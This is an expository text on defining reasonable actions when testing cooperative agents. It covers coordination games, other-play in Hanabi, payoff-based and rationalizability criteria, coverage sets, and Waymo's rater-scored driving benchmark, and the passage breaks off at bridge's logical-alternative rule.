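So far it has been clear which pairs of actions are good. In the lever game of Hu and colleagues, where nine levers are worth 1 point and a tenth is worth 0.9, the tester also has to decide which pairs count as good.

A player who wants the full point has no way to choose among the nine levers. Lee, Abate and Wooldridge (2025), in *Multi-agent coordination via communication partitions*, assume what they call the symmetry principle, under which players who can't communicate each assign probability $1/m$ to the other choosing any one of $m$ identical options. They point out that this describes what the players know and doesn't require anyone to choose at random. Someone who always pulls the third lever is just as unpredictable to a stranger as someone who draws lots. Either way, aiming for the full point earns about 0.11 on average,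 compared with 0.9 if both players choose the odd lever.

If the tester counts only a full point as good, the nine one-point levers are individually acceptable and the 0.9-point lever is not. The test then passes agents that can expect 0.11 points with a stranger and fails agents that would score 0.9 with each other. If the tester lowers the threshold to 0.9 points, all ten levers become acceptable and no agent can fail, so neither threshold identifies the sensible agents.

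The tester could instead accept only the odd lever. This is right if the partner has also reasoned its way to that lever, but wrong if the partner was trained by self-play and always pulls the same one of the other nine. Treutlein and colleagues note that an agent trained as the best response to a population of self-play agents would choose at random among those nine.

If the partner pulls the odd lever with probability $r$ and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random, the odd lever earns $0.9r$ on average and any other lever earns $(1-r)/9$. The odd lever is therefore better once $r$ is above about 0.11. The agent needs some confidence, though not much, that its partner will pull the odd lever, so what a test should accept depends on what the agent can reasonably believe about its partner.

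Labels can also change the answer. If the levers are numbered, two strangers might both choose lever 1. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tests language models on repeated lever games with equal payoffs. Each player sees the levers in its own random order, so the numbers can't help the players coordinate. A tester who leaves the numbers in may end up measuring whether two models share a habit, which could be useful to know but is a different skill.

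The same work includes another game where no choice stands out, and players succeed mostly if they happen to share an arbitrary convention. Failing at such a game is poor evidence that either player is bad at cooperating.

### Other-play and the ties it leaves

Other-play, which trains an agent against randomly relabelled versions of its partner, is an attempt to avoid arbitrary choices. Hu and colleagues begin with the set $\Phi$ of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping any of the nine equal levers, and maximise the average score over them:

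$$\max_{\sigma_1,\sigma_2}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\left[J(\sigma_1,\phi(\sigma_2))\right]$$

Nine of the levers have the same payoff, so a relabelling can switch a partner who pulls the third lever to any of the nine. A habit of pulling the third lever therefore scores badly. The remaining lever has a different payoff, so relabelling never moves it.

Hu and colleagues also tried other-play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. The maximum score is 25, and the relabellings swap the card colours. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 23.97 with their own training partners and 2.52 with agents from other runs. Agents trained with other-play scored 23.93 and 15.32. Twenty members of a board game club then averaged 15.75 points when playing with a more developed version of the other-play agent and 9.15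 with a self-play agent.

The other-play agents still had some arbitrary habits. One agent used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Swapping colours can't disrupt this convention, because every colour hint has the same meaning, but a stranger would have no reason to expect it.

Treutlein and colleagues prove that this is a general weakness. Their example has two identical levers and two rounds. In each round, the players earn 1 point if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. After the first round, each sees which lever the other pulled.

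In the first round, they can only guess, and they match half the time. If they don't match, they have to guess again. If they do match, they have something to build on, and there are two ways to use it. Both can repeat the lever they have just pulled, or both can switch to the other one. Either plan always succeeds in the second round, so its average score over the whole game is

$$\tfrac12(1+1)+\tfrac12(-1+0)=\tfrac12$$

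No plan does better under other-play. The relabellings make each player equally likely to pull either lever in the first round, so that round averages 0. After a match, the most they can earn in the second round is a guaranteed point. After a mismatch, nothing distinguishes the players, so both repeat their own lever with the same probability $p$. They match if exactly one repeats, which has probability $2p(1-p)$. This is at most one half, so the second round averages at most 0 after a mismatch.

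"Repeat" and "switch" are therefore both optimal, and other-play gives no reason to choose between them. If one player has learned to repeat and the other to switch, a match in the first round guarantees a mismatch in the second:

$$\tfrac12(1-1)+\tfrac12(-1+0)=-\tfrac12$$

If half of the training runs learn each plan, the average score when agents from separate runs are paired is 0, even though every agent has reached the best possible training score. Hu and colleagues argued that other-play was the best method for this kind of problem, but their proof assumed that only one policy could be optimal. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that ties between optimal policies could also explain the gap of more than 8 points remaining in Hanabi.

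The proposed remedy is to break ties consistently. Each designer trains several agents by other-play, then scores their games using a neural network with random weights that all the designers have agreed on. The designer keeps the agent with the highest average score. In the two-round game, agents from separate runs of this method came close to the optimal score of one half when paired.

The paper doesn't treat this as a real solution. If the designers can agree on a random network beforehand, they could also agree to repeat, and the aim was to avoid arbitrary agreements. A shared preference for simple plans would be a better reason to repeat. In a version with ten levers, the tie disappears on its own. After a match, the players can repeat one lever or switch to any of nine others, so only repeating is reliable.

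Another of their games raises a harder problem, because one player has an extra task that makes the two players distinguishable. After the players choose different levers, the optimal plan under other-play is for one player to switch to the other's lever while the other stays put. But the choice of which player switches looks arbitrary. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both players to choose at random again, even though this scores lower under other-play. A test that accepted only the highest-scoring policies would fail the agent they consider sensible.

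Later methods have also tried to suppress arbitrary conventions. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) rewards randomness unusually strongly during training. According to *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), this approach has produced the best Hanabi scores between agents trained from different seeds. The same paper notes that the game's symmetries limit what other-play can do, and proposes giving agents a shared signal of what both are attending to, which still helps when no symmetry is left.

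### When the agent's action is enough

A tester can judge the agent's action alone if every combination of individually acceptable actions is good, that is, if

$$G(h)=A_1(h)\times A_2(h)$$

Every acceptable action is then robust, and the list Knott and colleagues proposed works without changes. The two routes that never cross are an example.

The history can also rule out some of the partner's possible actions. If the partner is already holding a dish, the tester can leave out the pairs in which the partner fetches one, and fetching the onion becomes robust. Qi and colleagues' definition allows this because it defines robust actions relative to a stated set of partner strategies. But the agent must have been able to see that the partner was holding the dish.

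A convention has a similar effect if the agent could be expected to know it. Where everyone drives on the left, a tester can fail a car for driving on the right without looking at the other cars. Fixed roles can make a team less flexible, though. In another simulation by Qi and colleagues, two robot arms had to sort cubes without blocking each other. When one arm always had priority, they succeeded in 11 of 20 trials, partly because the other arm kept waiting even when the arm with priority was held up. With the adaptive strategy, they succeeded in all 20.

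If only some of the acceptable actions are robust, the tester can pass those immediately and check the others against what the partner did. Requiring a robust action would be too strict. In Cramped Room, for example, an agent that sees its partner turn towards the onions is right to fetch a dish.

If no action is robust and the history gives no clue, the tester has to judge the pair. A single clash is not enough to fail the agent, because when two robots both go left, either could have avoided it. Using several partners reduces the effect of luck, but it can also hide differences between agents. If half the partners in the charging-bay test go left and half go right, an agent that must choose at the same moment as its partner succeeds half the time whatever it does. To separate good agents from bad ones, the test has to run long enough for the agent to see what its partner is doing and respond,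 and the tester should check whether the two end up in different bays.

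## Defining reasonable actions by their payoff

Someone has to decide which pairs are good before a tester can check an action against them. One way is to calculate the payoff each action should earn, in points, and accept the actions that earn enough. When the agent plays with a partner, that payoff depends on what the tester assumes the partner will do.

### A margin below the best action

The simplest rule accepts any action that is nearly as good as the best one. Let $Q(h,a_1;\sigma_2)$ be the total reward the team can expect from history $h$ onwards if the agent takes action $a_1$ now and then plays as well as possible with a partner who follows $\sigma_2$. The margin rule accepts the set

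$$A_\varepsilon(h;\sigma_2)=\{a_1:\ \max_a Q(h,a;\sigma_2)-Q(h,a_1;\sigma_2)\le\varepsilon\}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the number of points the tester is willing to lose.

If $\varepsilon$ is zero, only the best actions pass, though several may tie. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) uses this version to check a teaching tool in a small grid world. The grid is simple enough to calculate exact values, and any optimal action counts as correct.

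*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) is an earlier example with an adjustable margin. It studies agents that act alone and were trained in a simulator that lacks something important. In the game Catcher, the agent had learned to catch falling fruit, but in the "real" version some of the fruit was bad and the agent couldn't see which. An oracle that could see everything judged the agent's actions, and a second program learned from these judgements to predict where the agent would make serious mistakes.

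The oracle's "acceptable function" accepted any action within a certain margin of the best one in that state. To set the margin, Ramakrishnan and colleagues calculated how far each action fell short of the best one in its state, sorted these gaps across all states, and used the gap at a chosen percentile as the cutoff. Their lenient oracle used the 95th percentile in Catcher and the 70th in FlappyBird, a game where the player steers a bird between pipes. Their strict oracle accepted only the optimal action.

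A tester who sets the cutoff as a percentile doesn't need to know how much a point is worth in each game. But a percentile accepts a fixed share of the possible mistakes, however serious they are. If 10% of them are disastrous, a cutoff at the 95th percentile accepts about half of the disastrous ones. For a kitchen agent, a margin in points or steps, such as the amount lost to one wasted trip, would be easier to defend.

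The cutoff also affected which kind of feedback looked better. Ramakrishnan and colleagues scored the second program's predictions from 0 to 1, counting both missed mistakes and false alarms. With the strict oracle in Catcher, reviewed demonstrations and corrections each scored about 0.48 on states the program had seen. With the lenient oracle, demonstrations scored 0.08 and corrections 0.64.

In larger tasks, the value of the best action may be unknown. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the tested agent with a challenger agent trained on records of the tested agent's play. It reports a fault if the challenger's payoff from the same starting state exceeds the tested agent's by more than a threshold, which is set to zero in all the experiments. The paper takes a challenger's failure to do better as confirmation that the tested agent is close to optimal,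 but a weak challenger would fail too.

Their method also assumes that neither the agent nor the world behaves randomly. If a partner's play varies, either agent could score higher by luck, so a tester would have to average over many games and allow a margin for noise.

### Two rules for an unknown partner

The margin rule needs a particular $\sigma_2$, which the agent usually doesn't know.

One alternative is to accept an action if it is a best response to at least one plausible partner. If $\mathcal{P}(h)$ is the set of partners that are plausible after history $h$, this some-partner rule accepts

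$$A_{\text{some}}(h)=\{a_1:\ a_1\in\arg\max_a Q(h,a;\sigma_2)\ \text{for some}\ \sigma_2\in\mathcal{P}(h)\}$$

This is close to Knott and colleagues' reasoning about the onion and the dish. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to whole policies. It defines a policy as rational if it is a best response to at least one policy the partner might follow.

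The other alternative is to use probabilities. The tester starts with a prior $b_0$, which says how likely each kind of partner is before the game, and updates it with Bayes' rule:

$$b(\sigma_2\mid h)\ \propto\ b_0(\sigma_2)\prod_t \sigma_2(a_{2,t}\mid h_t)$$

The product is the probability that a partner of this kind would have done everything the real partner has done so far. Let $V_b(h,a_1)$ be the total reward the agent can expect under this belief if it takes $a_1$ now and makes good use of whatever it learns later. The belief rule accepts

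$$A_b(h)=\{a_1:\ \max_a V_b(h,a)-V_b(h,a_1)\le\varepsilon\}$$

When only one choice remains, $V_b$ is the average of $Q$ over the possible partners. With more choices to come, that average is too high, because $Q$ is calculated as if the agent already knew its partner.

### Four corners

*Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (Rahman, Cui and Stone, 2023) includes a game that shows how much these rules can differ. Two agents each walk to one of four corners without seeing each other. Both then receive the same reward, which depends on the corners they reached.

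| | Partner at A | Partner at B | Partner at C | Partner at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent at A** | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| **Agent at B** | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| **Agent at C** | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| **Agent at D** | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

Suppose one round remains. The partner either always goes to A or always goes to B, and the agent has no evidence about which. The tester knows that it goes to A. With a margin of half a point for the margin rule and the belief rule, the results are:

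| Agent goes to | Average points | Margin rule | Some-partner rule | Belief rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| B | 5 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| C | 6 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| D | 6 | Fail | Fail | Pass |

No corner passes all three rules. The margin rule fails an agent that goes to B, even though the agent could not have known that A was better. The some-partner rule passes both gambles and fails the safe choices, even though the safe choices earn more on average. For a single decision under uncertainty, the belief rule gives the most sensible answer.

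The reasonable actions change with the evidence about the partner. If the agent thinks the partner will go to A with probability $q$, going to A earns $10q$ on average, going to B earns $10(1-q)$, and going to C or D earns 6, so A is best when $q$ is above 0.6.

Now suppose the agent can see its partner's first step, which is towards A. If an A partner takes that step 90% of the time and a B partner, who wanders a little, takes it 30% of the time, the updated belief is

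$$q=\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.3}=0.75$$

Going to A is now worth 7.5 points and only A passes.

Which actions are reasonable also depends on how many rounds remain. In the original game, the agent can't see its partner, so the reward at the end of each round is its only evidence about the partner. Going to A in the first of two rounds earns 5 points on average and reveals the partner, because the reward is either 10 or 0. The agent can then earn 10 in the second round, for an average total of 15. Going to C earns 6 with either partner and reveals nothing, so the agent earns 6 again in the second round, for a total of 12. With two rounds left, the belief rule therefore accepts A and B and rejects C and D.

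Agents can fall short of this standard in two ways. Rahman and colleagues describe a common design for working with unfamiliar partners, in which one component infers the partner's policy and another plays the best response to it. If such an agent simply assumed it had the likelier partner at $q=0.51$, it would go to A and expect 5.1 points when it could have had 6.

The opposite fault is to play safe for too long. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) warns that an agent trained to maximise its average reward over a population of partners may settle on one general policy that doesn't fully adapt to any of them. An agent that went to C for ten rounds would earn 60 points, while one that tried A first and then adapted would average 95.

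The belief rule's weak point is its prior. Two testers with different priors can disagree about whether an action is reasonable, and the agent may have learned from a population that neither prior describes. The some-partner rule seems to avoid this problem because it needs no probabilities.

### The case for accepting a best response to some partner

The argument for the some-partner rule starts from the principle that, to be fair, a test of judgement should fail an agent only for a mistake it could have avoided with the information it had. The agent doesn't know its partner's policy, and the history may be consistent with several. If a partner is plausible, the agent can reasonably expect that partner and is then right to play the best response to that partner. A best response to any plausible partner is therefore reasonable and should pass.

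The weakest step in the argument is the one from "plausible" to "reasonable to expect". Suppose the partner will go to A with probability 95% and to B with probability 5%. A partner who goes to B is unlikely but still plausible. Yet an agent that goes to B would score 0.5 points on average, compared with 9.5 for going to A, and most people would call that choice a mistake. The tester can fix the argument by counting partners as plausible only if they are fairly likely, but then has to estimate probabilities after all.

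Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that these best responses should pass, not that everything else should fail. Going to C isn't a best response to an A partner or a B partner, but it is the right choice for an agent that can't tell which partner it has. The same applies to waiting a moment to see where the partner is heading, which is pointless if the agent already knows.

A tester can make such actions acceptable by adding unpredictable partners. One of the hand-written partners that Rahman and colleagues use for evaluation goes to whichever of A and B is closer to its starting square. If each is closer half the time, the partner is equally likely to go to either, and the best responses for an agent that can't see it are C and D. Adding this partner makes all four corners acceptable.

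### When almost anything is a best response

The rule excludes less as the set of partners $\mathcal{P}$ grows. In Forced Coordination, serving a soup takes both cooks, so if the partner stands still all game, the team scores zero whatever the agent does. Every policy is then a best response to that partner, including one that deliberately sabotages the game, so a single such partner in $\mathcal{P}$ makes the test worthless.

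The rule excludes little when the agent may hold any belief about its partner. Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, proved that in a game with finitely many strategies, a strategy is a best response to some belief exactly when no other strategy does strictly better against everything the partner could do. *Equivalence between best responses and undominated* extends the result to a broad class of games with infinitely many strategies.

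The better strategy may be a random mixture of actions. In the four-corner game, staying in the middle earns 0. No single corner is always better, because each earns 0 with some partner. But choosing a corner at random earns at least 5 on average wherever the partner goes, so staying in the middle fails even the most permissive version of the rule, while all four corners pass.

The definition looks circular if the tester fixes this problem by leaving out partners who behave unreasonably. The tester would then need to know which behaviour is reasonable for a partner before using the rule to decide which behaviour is reasonable for the agent.

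Lauffer and colleagues' experiments show both the use and the limits of the rule. The researchers looked for partners that expose an agent's weaknesses without ruining the game. In Cramped Room, two earlier methods for producing varied partners yielded agents that stood in front of the dish supply so that nobody could serve.

Lauffer and colleagues instead trained the adversary only to earn reward with a helper agent, while they trained the helper to steer the adversary towards habits that would do badly with the agent under test. The resulting adversary moved counterclockwise, while the tested agent expected both cooks to move clockwise. The tested agent scored 240 points with its own training partner but only 4.6 with the adversary. Moving counterclockwise works well with a partner who does the same, so both agents pass the some-partner rule.

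The formal definition allows any partner, so sabotage would still count as a best response to a partner that makes scoring impossible. In practice, the training method probably avoids this because a helper that blocked everything would give the adversary no reward to learn from.

### Rationalizability

Game theorists had dealt with the circularity decades earlier. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce independently asked which strategies a player could justify by reasoning alone. Bernheim assumes that each player chooses the best strategy under some belief about the others, that this belief fits everything the player knows, and that all of this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A strategy consistent with these assumptions is rationalizable. Although game theorists usually call the other player an opponent,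 Bernheim notes that the players' interests may coincide.

For two players, the procedure begins with every strategy and deletes in rounds. Let $R_1^0$ and $R_2^0$ contain all of their strategies. Then

$$R_1^{k+1}=\{s_1:\ s_1\ \text{is a best response to some belief over}\ R_2^k\}$$

and likewise for the other player, until nothing more drops out. The tester never has to say in advance which partners are reasonable. The agent's list and the partner's list shrink together, so the circle does no harm.

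Here is an example with invented payoffs, in which the agent can do its own job or cover for its partner.

| | Partner works | Partner stands still |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent does its own job** | 20 | 0 |
| **Agent covers for its partner** | 10 | 5 |

Working is better for the partner than standing still whatever the agent does, so the first round eliminates standing still. Since the partner will then work, the agent does better by doing its own job than by covering, so the second round eliminates covering.

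This removes the idle partner, but it also rejects covering for a partner who has stopped moving, which a kitchen test should accept. Rationalizability assumes that partners choose best responses, and real partners sometimes don't. An agent that has watched its partner stand still for 50 steps has good evidence that the assumption is false for that partner.

In many coordination games, it also excludes almost nothing. All four corners survive, because each player can go to any corner expecting the other to go there for the same reason. All ten levers survive in the lever game. Bernheim himself calls the number of surviving strategies a severe problem.

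In one of Bernheim's examples, two players each name a positive integer and the lower number wins. Naming 1 is the only sensible choice. But 7 is a best response to a player who names 8, who could be expecting 9, and so on, so every number is rationalizable. Bernheim proposes requiring that a strategy still make sense when the other player has at least a tiny chance of taking each possible action. The same requirement helps in Forced Coordination. If the idle partner might occasionally pass an onion, the agent should be ready to use it, and sabotage is no longer as good as working.

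Bernheim doesn't think rationality can settle which of the surviving strategies a player should expect. Which belief is sensible depends on facts about the people involved. In an example he borrows, two people have to meet in New York without having agreed on a place. Two locals will tend to go to Grand Central Station and two tourists to the Empire State Building. If a local has to meet a tourist and each knows the other's habit, neither place is the obvious choice.

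### Sets that players have no reason to leave

Basu and Weibull (1991), in *Strategy subsets closed under rational behavior*, look for smaller groups of strategies that hold together. They take one list of strategies for each player, $X=X_1\times X_2$, and call $X$ closed if it contains every best response to every belief over the lists. Writing $\beta(X)$ for all those best responses, the condition is

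$$\beta(X)\subseteq X$$

A player who expects the other to stay within the list then has no reason to choose anything outside it. The rationalizable strategies form the largest set for which $\beta(X)=X$, and the minimal closed sets are the smallest.

In the four-corner game, "both go to A" is a closed set, and so is the equivalent set for each of the other three corners. Each of these sets corresponds to a convention. "Both go to A or B" isn't closed, because an agent that thinks its partner is equally likely to go to A or B should go to C or D. Adding C and D gives the whole game.

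This helps a tester who knows which convention a team follows. According to *Epistemically Robust Strategy Subsets* (2016), a rationalizable set gives reasons for including strategies, whereas a closed set gives reasons for excluding the strategies outside it. The exclusion also holds when the agent is slightly unsure what its partner will do. If the convention is A, going to A remains best as long as the agent is at least 60% sure that its partner will go there too.

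A stranger can't tell from the closed sets which convention applies. Basu and Weibull discuss a game in which two people want to be together but prefer different events. Each event is a closed set, and so is the whole game. Basu and Weibull consider the whole game a plausible agreement if the players can't settle on either event, but it includes the outcomes in which they go to different events.

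A tester can also build a closed set starting from the partners they have seen. *Epistemically Robust Strategy Subsets* gives a procedure that starts from a chosen collection of beliefs, adds all the best responses to them, and repeats until the set is closed. The result is the smallest closed set that contains those first best responses. A tester who starts with uncertainty between A and B gets all four corners, including the safe ones that the some-partner rule missed. The tester still has to choose the starting beliefs.

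### Partners seen in human data

The tester can start from recordings of human games instead of a definition of reasonable play. The tester fits models to the recordings and lets $\mathcal{P}$ contain only partners who behave like someone in them. This excludes a partner who blocks the serving counter all game, unless someone in the recordings does that. Lauffer and colleagues mention training with policies informed by human data as an alternative to their own method, which needs no human data.

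The main weakness is that a small sample can miss whole styles of play. If 5% of people have a certain style, a sample of 30 has a 21% chance of missing it ($0.95^{30}\approx0.21$). The test would then fail an agent that responded well to that style.

People in recordings also make mistakes. If a beginner forgets the dishes, always fetching a dish is a best response to that beginner, and the some-partner rule accepts it no matter how rare such beginners are. The recordings show how common each style is, so the tester can use those frequencies as the prior for the belief rule. With enough data, the tester has little reason to prefer the some-partner rule. But the data describe one group of players, and an agent may later work with other people or other AI systems.

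### Coverage sets as lists of acceptable behaviour

Rahman and colleagues approach the problem from the side of training. An agent that must work with any partner needs to be able to play a best response to each of them. They call a set of policies a coverage set if it contains at least one best response to every possible partner policy. In simplified form, where $\Pi$ contains all the partner policies, $C$ is a coverage set if

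$$\text{for every}\ \sigma_2\in\Pi\ \text{there is a}\ \sigma_1\in C\ \text{with}\ J(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)=\max_{\sigma}J(\sigma,\sigma_2)$$

Their full definition requires this from every history, not only from the start. A minimum coverage set is one that stops being a coverage set if any policy is removed. In the four-corner game, this set consists of the four policies that each go to a different corner.

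Rahman and colleagues estimate this set by training several agent policies, each with its own partner. Each policy must earn more with its partner than the other policies do, and each partner must earn more with its own policy than with the others. In the four-corner game, their method found all four policies.

Two earlier methods searched for partners that were as incompatible as possible. They found only corners A and B, which are worth 10 points and are completely incompatible with each other. They therefore missed the safe choices, C and D, which are worth 8 points and are fairly compatible with A and B.

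A minimum coverage set seems to provide a short, ready-made list of reasonable behaviours. In Forced Coordination, every policy is a best response to the idle partner, so any policy already in the set covers that partner, and the set doesn't have to include sabotage.

However, using this set as the list of passing actions would fail good agents, because the set has to include only one best response to each partner and can leave out equally good alternatives. For example, if two routes to the dishes are equally long and the choice never affects the partner, the set may include only one of them, chosen arbitrarily.

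Estimates can also be incomplete. In a game where two agents collect three objects together, there are six possible orders, and the minimum set contains one policy for each order. The method searched for six policies in each of four runs, but found five in three runs and four in the other. A tester who used one of these incomplete sets would fail an agent for collecting the objects in a missing order.

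The coverage set can also be too broad. Rahman and colleagues keep partners who sabotage the game with anyone except their intended teammate, because an agent might meet one. Suppose a partner helps only after the agent has carried a dish to the far corner and back. A coverage set needs a policy that does this, but a tester has no reason to accept the detour when the agent is with an ordinary partner.

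A better use for the method is to supply partners. If $\sigma_2^1,\dots,\sigma_2^K$ are the designated partners, minus any that make absurd demands or leave the agent nothing useful to do, a tester could accept every action that is nearly best with at least one of them:

$$A(h)=\bigcup_{k=1}^{K}A_\varepsilon(h;\sigma_2^k)$$

This restores the equally good routes, but not the safe choices if the tester knows only about A and B partners and uses a small margin. To restore those, the tester has to add unpredictable partners or apply the belief rule.

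## Defining reasonable actions by human judgement

A tester who defines reasonable actions by their payoffs has to choose a set of partners or a prior, and another tester may choose differently. The alternative is to ask people and count an action as reasonable if enough suitable judges would accept it, which doesn't require calculating its payoff.

If $n(a_1,h)$ of $N$ judges would accept action $a_1$ after history $h$, the acceptable set is

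$$A_\alpha(h)=\{a_1:\ n(a_1,h)/N\ge\alpha\}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of judges that must agree. The tester still has to choose the judges, set $\alpha$, and decide what the judges may know about the situation.

### Rating paths for a self-driving car

Driving is only partly cooperative. Everyone on the road wants to avoid a crash, but drivers have separate destinations and may gain by making others wait. Still, they often have several good options, and which ones are good depends on what other drivers do.

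*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents 4,021 recordings of unusual situations from Waymo, a self-driving car company. In one, the car has to avoid a falling scooter. A model receives camera images, the car's recent motion and a route instruction (left, right or straight on), and plans the car's path for the next five seconds. Many earlier tests measured how far the planned path was from the one the car took. Xu and colleagues object that several paths may be reasonable, so they had people rate the alternatives.

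Trained raters first watch the whole 20-second recording and pick the critical moment, the earliest point at which the problem is visible on camera. They are told to choose a frame in which the car has already begun to respond, for example by braking. An existing prediction model then generates up to 64 paths from that moment, and software narrows these to a varied sample, usually fewer than 12. The raters choose three of them. At least one must be appropriate, and the other two should be different kinds of manoeuvre, which may be worse.

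Each path starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. They may deduct more when several faults combine. The best of the three paths always scores at least 6, which Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for a safe and feasible path.

Applied literally, this scale deducts little for serious faults. A path that leads to a collision but has no other fault would still score 8 points. Raters would probably find a second fault, such as a late reaction, but a path with two major faults would still score 6 unless the raters deducted extra points.

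The raters also know more than the driver did, because they can skip ahead in the recording and see what the other road users did next. Suppose a driver slows down for a pedestrian who might step out, and the pedestrian stays on the kerb. A rater who knows this may deduct a point for unnecessary braking, even if slowing down was right at the time. The margin rule has the same problem when testers use it to judge an agent against a partner policy that only they know.

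The other road users in the recording don't react to the new path either. In the example of the two cars that meet in a narrow lane with a waiting bay, driving on looks right and waiting looks hesitant if the oncoming car pulled into the bay in the recording. If it drove on, waiting looks right. The ratings therefore show which action fits the partner's recorded response.

### Scoring a new path against the rated ones

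A model's path will rarely match a rated path exactly, so Xu and colleagues compare them using the Rater Feedback Score (RFS). They allow some tolerance around each rated path, in the shape of a rectangle, at 3 and 5 seconds. Suppose path $i$ has rating $s_i$, and at one of these times the model's path is $\Delta_{\text{lng}}$ metres ahead of or behind it and $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ metres to the side. With tolerances $\tau_{\text{lng}}$ and $\tau_{\text{lat}}$, the score for that time is

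$$s_i\times0.1^{\max(d_i-1,\,0)},\qquad d_i=\max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}},\frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right)$$

Inside the rectangle, $d_i$ is at most 1 and the model gets the full rating. Outside it, the score falls by a factor of ten for each further multiple of the tolerance. Xu and colleagues take the highest score over the three rated paths, average the results for 3 and 5 seconds, and raise any result below 4 to 4.

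For a car that starts at 11 metres per second (about 40 km/h) or faster, the tolerances are 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways at 3 seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres at 5 seconds. They shrink at lower starting speeds, falling to half these values below 1.4 metres per second.

Here are three scores for a car in the faster range. The rated path nearest to the model's path is rated 10 and differs from it only sideways. The other two rated paths are far away.

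| Position | Distance at 3 s | Distance at 5 s | Calculation | RFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | 0.8 m | 1.4 m | $10\times0.1^0$ | 10 |
| Just outside | 1.2 m | 2.16 m | $10\times0.1^{0.2}$ | 6.3 |
| Far outside | 3 m | 5.4 m | $10\times0.1^2=0.1$, raised to 4 | 4 |

The score drops steeply. At 3 seconds, a path 1 metre to the side gets all 10 points, but one 1.4 metres to the side gets slightly less than 4.

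Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the official page for the competition that uses this score, defines it slightly differently. This version uses the closest rated path instead of the highest-scoring one, and applies the floor of 4 only outside the rectangles. A model that copies a path rated 2 would then score 2, while a model that takes a path unlike any of the three would score 4. This makes some sense, because the raters have judged the first path to be bad and haven't judged the second.

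### The average of two good paths

In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the rated paths include staying in lane and changing lane. The model's path ran between the two at high speed and received the minimum score.

A path halfway between two good ones can be much worse than either. Suppose half of all drivers pass 2 metres to the left of a box on the road and half pass 2 metres to the right. A path straight into the box is always 2 metres from the recorded driver's path. A path to the left matches the recording half the time and is 4 metres off the other half, so its average error is also 2 metres. With squared distances, which penalise large errors more, hitting the box scores better, with an average error of 4 compared with 8 for passing on either side. Similarly, in the Coordination Ring kitchen, an agent that averaged clockwise and counterclockwise movement would stand still.

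Because RFS compares a path with each rated path separately, it can give a low score to a path that runs between two of them, but it doesn't always do so. Suppose the lanes are 3.6 metres wide, staying in lane and changing lanes are both rated 10, and the lane change is half complete at 3 seconds and complete at 5. A car that travels at the same speed but drifts only half as far is 0.9 metres from both rated paths at 3 seconds and 1.8 metres from both at 5. If it started at 40 km/h or more, it is within tolerance both times and scores 10, although it ends up straddling two lanes. The path in Waymo's example probably scored so low partly because of its speed.

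### Distance error and current scores

Xu and colleagues compared RFS with average distance error for 19 models that other researchers had submitted. Models with smaller distance errors tended to have better RFS, but the relationship was weak. WayNet had one of the smallest distance errors, 2.8 metres, but a much lower RFS than most. HMVLM had one of the highest RFS values, although many models had smaller distance errors.

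The two measures can also improve together. *NTR* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) added a training step that makes a planner retain more detail from the camera images. The planner's RFS rose from 7.71 to 8.00, and its distance error over five seconds fell by about 10%.

According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, the company held no formal competition in 2026 but kept the leaderboards open. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) reports the best published score on the hidden test, 8.135, achieved by controlling how strongly a model's written reasoning influences its driving. The previous best was 8.079. *SWIFT* (2026) reports 8.005.

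| Model | RFS | Average distance error over 5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Seo and Joa | 8.135 | – |
| Li and colleagues, two models combined | 8.046 | – |
| SWIFT | 8.005 | 2.60 m |
| Waymo's baseline | 7.528 | 3.02 m |
| MTR-VP | 7.343 | 3.35 m |
| MTR-VP with blank images | 7.341 | 3.35 m |
| OpenEMMA | 5.158 | 12.48 m |

Small score differences between the top-scoring methods may mean little. Li and colleagues trained two copies of their model that differed only in the random seed, and the copies scored 7.998 and 7.945. That gap is about as large as the one between the best and second-best published methods.

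The two MTR-VP rows are more worrying. Keskar, Trivedi and Greer (2025), in *MTR-VP*, replaced their planner's camera images with blank ones, and its score barely changed. They conclude that the planner had learned to rely on the car's past motion and make almost no use of the images. Yet the dataset includes these recordings because something unusual is happening on the road. A planner that can't see it still earns about 80% of the best published system's points above the floor.

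The choice of critical moment may partly explain this. The raters pick a frame in which the car has already begun to respond, so its recent motion hints at the right answer. A tester who uses recordings of a kitchen game could make the same mistake by starting the test just after the human cook has turned towards the dishes.

### Logical alternatives in bridge

Officials at bridge tournaments also have to decide what a reasonable player might do. In contract bridge, two partnerships compete, and partners can't see each other's cards. The players bid in turn before the play, and partners agree in advance what each bid will show about the bidder's hand. These agreements are called the partnership's methods.

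In bridge, partners may exchange information only through their bids and plays. But a long pause before passing also reveals information, usually that the player nearly bid. Under Law 16 of the World Bridge Federation's *2017 Laws of Duplicate Bridge*, the player's partner may not choose an action that the pause clearly suggests if there was a "logical alternative".
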